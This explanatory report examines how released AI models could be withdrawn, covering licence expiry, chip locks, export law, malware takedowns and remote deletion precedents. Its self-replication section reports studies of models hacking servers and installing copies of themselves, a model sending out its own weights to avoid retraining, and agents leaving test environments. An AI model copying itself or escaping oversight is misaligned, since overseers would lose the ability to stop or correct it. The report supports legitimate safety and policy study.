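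|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 90% | 3% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 57% | 14% |
| 1 day | 1 day | None | All |

An outage can have the same effect as a withdrawal. In NVIDIA's tests, a machine that can't reach the key service fails to start the model, just as it does after the provider has disabled the key. Chrome instead keeps its small built-in models if Google's server doesn't respond, which protects users from Google's outages but makes withdrawal less dependable.

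A provider can reduce the problem by issuing 30-day licences but having devices check in every day. A connected device would then learn of a withdrawal within a day, and a short outage would not stop anyone from using the model. Only a device that stayed offline could keep running a withdrawn model until its licence expired.

Some computers stay offline for good reasons. With a 30-day licence, a research ship without a connection for six weeks would lose its model even though nobody had withdrawn it. Other owners might disconnect on purpose to keep using a withdrawn model until its licence expires. A fixed licence period applies equally to both. The provider could give the ship a longer licence after checking who runs it, but this is practical only for a few known customers, not for millions of anonymous ones.

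The limit can also be an amount of computation instead of a period of time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences of this kind for AI chips. An owner who stayed offline would still use up the licence by running the model.

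## Locks built into the chip

An owner can copy a model's weights or run them with different software, but the model still needs a processor, so several researchers have proposed putting the lock in the AI chip. The chip would stop or slow down unless it held a current licence, a small file that a regulator has digitally signed. Most of these researchers want to stop chip smuggling and unapproved training of powerful models. Using a chip to withdraw a model that people already have is a different and harder task.

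### Offline licensing

The basic design is called offline licensing because the chip can check its licence without a connection. Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND outlined it, as did the Washington think tank CNAS (2024). Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, then worked out a simple version in detail:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identification number, by email if necessary. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence that contains this number, a licence number and an allowance of work.
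2. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks the regulator's signature, checks that the licence is for this chip, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records its number and adds the allowance to a meter. Otherwise the chip refuses to calculate anything.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

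Petrie measures work in clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's calculations. The example licence allows 10^15 of them. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre AI chip, would use them up in just under seven days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a version in which the chip may then slow down instead of stopping.

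To disable a chip, the regulator stops issuing licences. An owner who expected this could stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old ones before they send more. The chip also needs a permanent record of used licences that the owner can't erase, and current chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If each licence takes one bit and 100 bits have to last five years, each licence must cover about 18 days. Alternatively, the chip can generate a random number whenever it needs a licence and accept only a licence that contains that number, which prevents reuse without a permanent record.

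Petrie's design needs only new firmware (the built-in software that starts a chip). NVIDIA's documentation suggests that its H100 chip already has the necessary security features, and Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust version of the design would take about six months to develop. Owners of chips already sold could also use the firmware, but they would have to install it themselves. A government could require the update, or a manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. Someone with the right equipment could still attack the chip physically.

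### Thousands of switches on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through the chip to make physical attacks impractical. Each block controls a simple but essential step, such as an addition or the routing of data, and does not perform it without a current licence. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

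An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas a single successful attack is usually enough to defeat a computer system's defences. Petrie also proposes mixing several kinds of block, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not open them all. One kind, which uses no cryptography, stores 10,000 secret bits and requires each licence to contain 50 of them that the block picks at random. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret and would have to guess the other 25 of the 50 bits requested. Trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) combinations would take about a year at one guess per second.

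The blocks stop the chip when no message arrives. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. Like Flash Player's expiry date, the blocks therefore work on hardware that stays offline.

The design gives great power to whoever holds the signing keys. A thief who copied them could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign together. Licences should last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work.

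A related proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would let a regulator set rules more detailed than switching a chip on or off. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2024 memo, presented an early version, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A second processor next to the AI chip would check what the chip was doing, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne consider putting the checks in the network controller, which links a chip to the others in its cluster. A large training run needs constant traffic over those links, so the controller is a good place to enforce a limit on the run's size.

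Locks built into the chip are still designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness and lists off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licences among those that need further research and development.

### Stopping one model

A basic chip licence can't distinguish between models. Suppose a hospital's server runs a withdrawn model and three harmless ones. If the regulator refuses to renew the server's licences, all four stop. Refusal makes sense for a cluster of smuggled chips, but the hospital would lose three models the regulator didn't mean to take away.

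To stop only the withdrawn model, the chip would have to recognise it. All language models run as long series of multiplications with large tables of numbers. GLM-5.3 and a copy without its safeguards can do the same operations in the same order, with slightly different numbers. A list of banned files would be as easy to evade on a chip as on a laptop.

A chip that ran only approved models would be much harder to bypass, because an altered copy would not be on the approved list. Apple's compulsory approval works this way on the iPhone. With such a chip, researchers would also need permission to run each model they fine-tuned.

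*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a licence that specifies a model, a budget and a period of validity. A regulator or other authority signs the licence online, and the chip then enforces the limits offline. The chip also has to confirm that the weights in its memory belong to the named model, because otherwise an owner could give a banned model an approved name. A trusted execution environment could make this check, but the owner could then run only approved software.

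### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already tried to make consumer hardware detect and restrict one use. In early 2021, people were buying so many of its graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant doing repetitive calculations for a reward, that video game players struggled to find them. NVIDIA sold its new GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, while games ran normally.

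According to NVIDIA, the chip, its firmware and the driver (the program through which the computer uses the card) checked one another to stop anyone removing the limit. In March 2021 NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver without the limit. The company withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded copies. In May it extended the limit to newly made versions of several other cards. It did not slow down cards it had already sold, so even this was not a restriction imposed after purchase.

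Programmers found ways around the limiter. By August 2021 the program NBMiner could recover about 70% of a card's full mining speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that recovered all of it. That September, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and users soon reported that a new NVIDIA driver no longer applied the limit.

The limiter lasted about 15 months before someone defeated it completely, even though mining should have been easy to recognize. Ethereum miners all had to use the same algorithm to earn anything, whereas people can run an AI model in many altered forms. But miners had an unusually direct financial motive, and part of the lock was in a driver on their own computers. A lock entirely in the chip might last longer. Petrie expected offline licensing to be simpler to build than the mining limiter because it doesn't need to distinguish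 one kind of work from another. That also means it can't withdraw a single model.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have so far concentrated on where chips go. A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to catch advanced AI chips being smuggled to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a news report saying that the original bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches.

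*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for the exported chips that it covers. The mechanism has to help show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, which is not the same as being able to switch the chip off. It could be software, hardware or periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who expects the inspectors can move incriminating items first.

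One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message from a server in a known place and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance in km ≈ 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies within 1 millisecond is no more than about 100 km away. Its owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Real networks also add delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country.

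The industry's trade association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, disputes this. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the request for comment.

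NVIDIA's later actions support Foster on the narrow point of feasibility. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a chip's identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It relies partly on communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

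Three days later Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. One of those two would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict exports of chip-making equipment. The combined bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

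Location checks could later support a lock. If chips needed licences, a regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a chip it found in the wrong country.

### NVIDIA's objection to kill switches

NVIDIA has accepted location checks for some customers but publicly rejects kill switches. In the summer of 2025, some US lawmakers wanted controls in its chips, while China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip already contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, answered both in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

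Reber's strongest argument is that a kill switch would create a single point of failure and help hackers, in chips that also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. Petrie's safeguards for the keys reduce the danger, but a hospital with locked chips would still depend on an outside party to keep renewing the chips' licences. Large companies do lose signing credentials. In 2022 a group of hackers stole data from NVIDIA, demanded that it remove the mining limiter, and leaked certificates that criminals then used to make malware look like genuine NVIDIA software.

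Reber also compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read encrypted communications, and researchers found serious flaws in it. The comparison is weaker for offline licensing, which doesn't require access to anyone's data and doesn't have to be secret. Petrie has published the design, and an owner who applies for licences knows that the chip needs them.

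Reber rejects the remote wipe function on phones as a precedent because it is optional and the user controls it. That is true, but Google's removal of malware and Apple's revocation of notarization are closer comparisons because the company decides when to use them. They only partly help advocates of chip locks, since an Android owner can switch off Play Protect's scanning. NVIDIA's mining limiter is a more awkward precedent for the company because buyers of cards with the limiter had no official way to turn it off. However, it slowed only one activity, and NVIDIA had announced it.

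Trust also affects sales. A foreign buyer might refuse a chip that an American regulator could disable, and the Chinese inquiry shows that even suspicion of such a feature causes trouble. Petrie suggests that manufacturers could benefit, because governments might let them sell locked chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. It is unclear how many of those customers would want them.

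### Hardware without a lock

Even if Congress required a lock tomorrow, most devices that can run a model would not have one. The CNAS proposal covers high-performance data-centre chips, and the Chip Security Act covers advanced chips sent abroad. Neither covers phones, laptops or ordinary desktop computers. NVIDIA says its existing chips contain no kill switch, and a firmware lock would work on them only if their owners installed it.

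At 4 bits per parameter, each gigabyte of memory holds 2 billion parameters, so a laptop with 16 GB could hold a model of roughly 32 billion parameters and a desktop with 256 GB one of roughly 512 billion. The actual limits are somewhat less because calculations and other programs also need memory. The 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 would not fit on such a desktop even at 1.8 bits per parameter, the compression that let Mistral Large 4 fit, because it would still take about 630 GB.

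A lock on data-centre AI chips would therefore not affect nearly all smaller open-weight models, or compressed copies of some very large ones. An ordinary server with enough memory can run the other very large models slowly without any AI chip. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion parameters to produce each fragment of text, which amounts to 26 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A server that reads 300 GB from memory per second could produce at most about 11 fragments a second, which is fast enough for one person reading the answer.

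Chip locks would also have to withstand an attacker who needs only a few chips. Petrie's main aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, while Mistral's compressed version of its model runs on four. An attacker might spend a large sum breaking the locks on four chips, or buy four older ones that never had a lock. Locks would be much more effective against someone who wanted to serve a withdrawn model to millions of people or train a successor, because either would take far more chips.

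## Stolen copies and copies made by the AI itself

A model can also end up on machines whose users never accepted the provider's terms. An intruder may steal the weights from the provider's network, or someone with authorized access may leak them. An AI system might copy itself to a computer its provider does not control, for example by renting a server or breaking into one.

Whoever runs such a copy wants it to keep running, so a warning or a revoked licence achieves nothing. A thief probably uses a private or rented machine, but if the copy runs on a hacked server, the server's owner would be glad to have it removed.

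### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through several torrents, and that someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

On 20 March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice for a network of 403 repositories, made up of one original and other users' copies of it, called forks (Meta, 2023). Meta alleged that all or most of the forks infringed its rights as much as the original did. Because the network had more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all of them without requiring a separate complaint about each.

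One letter therefore dealt with 403 pages on one site, but it had no effect on the torrents or on files people had already downloaded. Enthusiasts were soon running LLaMA on their own laptops, and llama.cpp, a program for running models, takes its name from it.

Meta later published stronger models, such as Llama 3.1, for anyone to download, so the leak soon mattered little. If the leaked model had been dangerous, Meta and several governments would presumably have tried much harder to remove the copies.

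### When police delete malware from other people's computers

The nearest precedent for removing an unauthorised model comes from police operations against malware. In three well-documented cases, investigators changed or deleted malware on victims' computers, usually without asking the owners first.

The American part of each operation relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. This rule lets one judge authorise remote searches across the country when investigators suspect someone of damaging computers without permission and the damaged computers are in at least five judicial districts. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI could ask for another when it ran out.

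#### Emotet

Emotet spread through spam emails and then installed other malware, such as ransomware, on the computers it infected. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), infected computers tried to contact the criminals' servers roughly every fifteen minutes. Police outside the United States gained access to some of these servers in January 2021 and replaced a file on them with their own. Infected computers downloaded the new file as a routine update. It changed the malware's encryption keys and server list, so the computers began contacting the police and the criminals lost control of them.

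The police identified about 1.6 million computers worldwide that had been infected at some point since April 2020, including more than 45,000 in the United States. In the first three and a half weeks, only about 2,000 American computers received the police file. A computer had to be switched on and reach the right server to get it, and some owners may already have cleaned or replaced their machines.

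The file cut the connection to the criminals but left other malware in place, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. On 25 April the police triggered an uninstall of Emotet on roughly one million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that Emotet was running again almost ten months after the January takedown. The police had cleaned the computers, but somebody still had the malware and could infect new ones.

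The legal position was less clear in Germany, whose federal police took part. Critics there argued that the police had exceeded their powers. A paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, describes a bill to give the federal police clear powers to ward off cyberattacks.

#### Microsoft Exchange servers

In early 2021, hackers used unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to break into tens of thousands of organisations' servers. They left behind web shells, small scripts that let them return and give the server commands. Microsoft published a fix and detection tools in March, and many owners cleaned their servers, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of the month. The FBI expected that most of the remaining victims would never remove them, because the files were hard to find or the victims lacked the skill.

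The U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) explains that the FBI got in the same way as the hackers, through web shells whose passwords it had. Investigators opened each web shell, copied it as evidence and used it to order the server to delete the shell. They had tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert to make sure it would not harm anything else. The court also allowed the FBI to delay telling the owners for up to 30 days, because the hackers might have changed the web shells if they had heard of the operation.

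The operation removed one early group's web shells from hundreds of servers. It did not fix the flaws in Exchange or look for other hacking tools, according to *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*. An owner who did nothing afterwards could be hacked again in the same way. The FBI wrote only that it had cleaned as many systems as it could.

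#### PlugX

PlugX is older malware that hackers working for the Chinese government used to steal files. One version spreads on USB drives and contacts a server at a fixed internet address. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) describes how two researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over that address for $7. Over six months, they saw contacts from 2.5 million other internet addresses in more than 170 countries.

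When this version of PlugX receives a command to delete itself, it removes its files and the settings that start it automatically, stops running and erases the program. French police had gained access to the server, and the FBI worked with them to send the command to American machines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* reports that at least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. By the time the last of nine warrants expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the department's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

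Dividing one number by the other would give a misleading success rate, because a computer's IP address can change and many computers can share one. In December 2024 the FBI still believed that many American computers were infected with PlugX. An infected USB drive can't be cleaned remotely while it is unplugged, and it can infect a clean computer years later. Security Affairs reports that the researchers did not think PlugX could be completely eradicated. The researchers offered each country a choice between cleaning only the computer and cleaning attached USB drives as well.

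Other governments were slow to take up the offer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing the malware, and removal went ahead in ten. The command was free, Sekoia had built a website for sending it, and no honest owner wanted the malware, so the obstacles were probably mostly legal and administrative.

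| Operation | How investigators reached the malware | Machines | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | Servers that supplied its updates | Roughly 1 million in the April uninstall | Other malware, and people able to rebuild the network |
| Exchange, 2021 | The hackers' web shells and passwords | Hundreds of US servers | Unfixed flaws and any other hacking tools |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | The server that gave it commands | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Infected USB drives and machines that made no contact |

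### What an unauthorised model copy would offer

All three clean-ups used a remote-control channel that the hackers had built. Criminals who want to control thousands of other people's computers need malware that accepts commands, and anyone who takes over the channel can send commands too.

A stolen model can run without a channel for remote removal. The thief controls the machine it runs on, and common weights files have no built-in delete command and do not connect to any server. Police could get into the machine remotely only through some other weakness, such as a flaw in the thief's operating system or a reused password.

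Police might have more ways to reach a model that copied itself to hacked servers. If a person had released it and wanted to keep directing it, it would probably contact a server or an account that police could take over, as they did with Emotet. Copies that coordinated with each other would need some shared means of communication, which police might also be able to take over. But a copy that had its own weights, instructions and software to run the model could keep working without either kind of contact.

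The law also fits hacked servers better, because Rule 41(b)(6)(B) covers computers that someone has damaged without authorisation, and a thief's own computer is not one of these. The owner of a hacked server would normally want to help and could wipe the machine without waiting for a remote command. Many PlugX victims did not know they were infected, but an owner is more likely to notice a model that takes up more than 100 GB and keeps expensive AI chips busy.

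### Whether models can copy themselves

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI, uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure how well AI models can copy themselves. RepliBench divides the job into obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. In one task, a model has to pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud company.

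AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing a copy and keeping it running.

To copy itself, a model would have to complete several tasks in a row, so a 60% score on separate tasks does not mean that it would succeed in 60% of attempts. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages and the stages were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). AISI's tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones, and in 2025 AISI considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

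#### A test of the whole process

Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the stages together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They set up one machine with an AI agent and another with a deliberately flawed website, then told the agent to break into the second machine and install a complete copy of a model there. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

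The open-weight models, all from the Qwen family, copied themselves. The hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reach their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The hosted models' scores therefore measure how well they could break in and install a model, but not whether they could steal their own weights from a company's servers.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
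|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |

Refusals greatly affected some models' scores. GPT-5.4, for example, refused in 46 of 82 runs. But people can remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse, as they did with GLM-5.3, so the scores without refusals better indicate what open-weight models could do if misused.

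Anthropic's models improved mostly at the copying step. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target machine in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it. This was one demonstration. In a larger set of trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% for the second copy in a chain and 6% for the third.

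The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no defences and a login password stored where the agent could find it, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Outside a laboratory, an agent would first have to find a vulnerable server with enough AI chips and disk space, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. But Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since the test, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, so breaking in is now less of an obstacle than these scores suggest.

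#### How fast copies could multiply

A simple calculation shows why the speed of the response matters. Suppose that each copy has a probability p of making another copy in an hour, and that defenders then remove a share r of all copies. Starting from one copy, the expected number after n hours is

expected copies = ((1 + p) × (1 − r))^n

If p = 0.33, the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, and no copies are removed, one copy becomes about 940 in a day. The number of copies shrinks only if r is greater than p ÷ (1 + p), so defenders would have to remove about a quarter of all copies every hour. If p = 0.06, one copy becomes about four in a day, and removing 6% an hour is enough.

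The calculation assumes an endless supply of easy targets, which does not exist, so real growth would slow early. The assumption of one attempt an hour is realistic, since Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. They also cite a median of 10 days for a company to notice an intruder. Removing a quarter of all copies every hour would be far faster than the Emotet operation, which took more than three weeks to reach 2,000 American computers.

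#### Whether a model would try

Air and colleagues told the models what to do, so their results show ability but not inclination. Other tests check whether models copy themselves without being told to. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent has to keep a service running while an automatic process repeatedly shuts down parts of it, and the testers check whether the agent responds by copying itself to other machines. Air and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. When given an opportunity to send out its own weights, the model did so in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

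These situations were artificial, and AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped self-replication from the abilities that automatically trigger stricter safeguards or hold up a release. In October 2026, however, Anthropic warned that models might soon be able to self-replicate, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*.

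In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test acted on outside systems without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one in which agents did so in 10 of 122 runs. An agent that leaves its test environment has not necessarily copied its weights. If it runs on a hosted model, the provider can still stop it by refusing its requests.

### Cutting off the machine

When nobody can send a delete command to a copy, the remaining option is to disable the machine running it or cut that machine's network connection. A cloud company can do this fastest, by shutting down the customer's server, and many people who stole a large model would need to rent a server. The company can also keep the disk, which preserves evidence and lets it restore the server if the shutdown was a mistake.

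The cloud company first has to know which customer to cut off, but it normally rents out machines without examining what runs on them. Routine inspection would reduce every customer's privacy, and cutting off the wrong customer could stop a hospital's software. Cloud companies could check customers' identities before renting them powerful machines, but AISI tests for the possibility that a capable model could pass such checks.

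The Emotet investigation gives an idea of the work involved. The FBI told more than 20 American hosting companies about roughly 45 compromised addresses and alerted authorities in more than 50 countries to hundreds more. Each company then had to act on its own. Smaller models are harder to reach this way. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and a compressed copy fits on a good home computer.

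Internet providers can also block a machine's traffic, and network owners can do so within their own networks, as Hugging Face did to its intruder in July 2026. Blocking stops a self-copying model from spreading and keeps a thief from offering a stolen model to the public, but someone sitting at the machine can still run the model. Blocking can also disconnect innocent people, because many customers may share one internet address.

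Police can stop a copy from being used by seizing the hardware, even if the machine is offline. They need the machine's location, a court order and a government willing to enforce it. A raid also doesn't remove backups kept elsewhere. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights, its government would be very unlikely to send police to recover them. Chip licences could eventually stop some machines that nobody can find or access, but no such system exists yet.

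### Options for a worldwide emergency

If an AI system had spread to thousands of machines in many countries, acting on one machine at a time might be too slow. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) examines three options governments might use instead: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to counter the rogue system. It concludes that existing tools might not work against a system that had spread worldwide.

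The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion can destroy electronics over a huge area, so nobody would need to find the copies. It would also damage power grids, hospitals and water supplies, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosion for an attack. Shielded computers might survive, and some of them might hold a copy. To justify using such a pulse, a government would have to believe that the AI threatened more lives than the loss of electricity across a continent.

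Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but payments, deliveries and emergency services depend on it. No one authority can switch it off, because thousands of companies and governments run its parts, and engineers designed it to keep working when some parts fail. A shutdown would slow the spread of copies without deleting any, and they could start spreading again when the connection returned. It would also cut off the defenders, who need the network to coordinate and send software fixes.

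The specialised AI tools could hunt for copies of the rogue system or occupy the computing power it needed. They would do less immediate damage than a pulse or a shutdown, but they would have to be at least as good as the rogue system at getting into computers. To keep up with it, they might also have to copy themselves onto machines without the owners' permission, and governments would then need a reliable way to withdraw them.

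## Who may order a withdrawal, and how the power goes wrong

Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindle e-readers in the summer of 2009, about a year before Google first deleted an app from a phone. A publisher had put the book in Amazon's store without the rights holder's permission. Amazon refunded the price, which for one customer was $3.20, according to Kellogg (2009) in the *Los Angeles Times*.

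The refund didn't cover everything customers lost. Justin Gawronski, a high-school student in Michigan, was between a quarter and halfway through the book and had taken notes on his Kindle. His notes survived, but the passages they referred to were gone. Similarly, if a business had fine-tuned an AI model on its own records and the model was then withdrawn, a refund of the licence fee wouldn't replace the work it had built on the model.

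Gawronski and a customer in California sued for breach of contract, interference with their property and violation of a US law against computer misuse. Amazon apologised, offered affected customers $30, and settled the case that September for $150,000. SlashGear's *Amazon 1984 ebook case settled* quotes the promise Amazon made about books on devices in the United States. It would not remotely delete or change them unless:

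- the customer agreed;
- the customer asked for a refund or failed to pay;
- a court or regulator ordered it;
- it was reasonably necessary to protect the customer, the device or the network, for example from malicious code.

Engadget's *Amazon clarifies Kindle book-deletion policy, can still delete books* (2009) objected that the exception for court and regulatory orders would still allow the same kind of deletion. SlashGear viewed the exception more favourably because a rights holder would now need a court order, not just a complaint to Amazon. That is an improvement, but the wording also allows deletion on a regulator's order and doesn't require Amazon to warn anyone first. Parekh, in *Amazon Settles Kindle Digital Book Deletion for $150K*, notes that the promise doesn't cover other companies' applications. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether the deletion was lawful.

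### Apps that Apple withdrew on a government's account

In July 2025, iPhone users in the EU could no longer download iTorrent, an app for sharing files through BitTorrent, from AltStore PAL, one of the alternative stores that EU law requires Apple to allow. TorrentFreak's *Apple Revokes EU Distribution Rights for Torrent Client* reports that Apple had withdrawn developer Daniil Vinogradov's right to distribute apps outside its own store without warning him. When he asked for a reason, Apple sent a generic message and later said that its escalation team was looking into it. AltStore PAL's staff couldn't get an explanation either.

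On 28 August, the day after TorrentFreak published its article, Apple said it had removed the app's notarization to comply with "government sanctions-related rules in various jurisdictions". Vinogradov lived in Malta but reportedly had a Russian developer account. Sanctions law may well have left Apple no choice, but that doesn't explain weeks of silence. A developer wrongly matched to a sanctions list can't correct the mistake without knowing that sanctions are the issue.

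Revoking notarization can also stop installed copies, but the complaints TorrentFreak describes were only about failed downloads. 9to5Mac's *Torrent app unavailable at AltStore PAL following apparent notarization revocation by Apple* recalls an earlier dispute over Mini vMac, a program that imitates old Macintosh computers. Apple objected to the use of the Mac name and to running Apple's operating system on other companies' hardware. It was using a system best known for blocking malware to enforce its software licence.

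ICEBlock is a more political case. The app let iPhone users report where they had seen agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, has sued several US officials with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026) gives Aaron's account. Apple approved the app in April 2025 after a review that involved its lawyers, then removed it from the store on 2 October, when more than a million people had signed up. That day Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, said officials had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app".

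Apple told Aaron that existing users would keep the app but could not download it again or restore it from a backup. Apple had therefore delisted ICEBlock without disabling it. Even so, use of the app has been declining without further action by Apple. Users can't get security updates, and many, including Aaron, lost the app when they replaced their phones. Since American iPhone users have no other official source of apps, the delisting also prevented nearly all new installations.

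Aaron appealed at once. Apple replied the next day and repeated that information from law enforcement showed the app's purpose was to give locations that "can be used to harm" officers. Apple's published guideline covers content that is *likely* to harm people, which is a stricter test. Apple did not show Aaron the information or name the agency that supplied it, so he had little to argue against.

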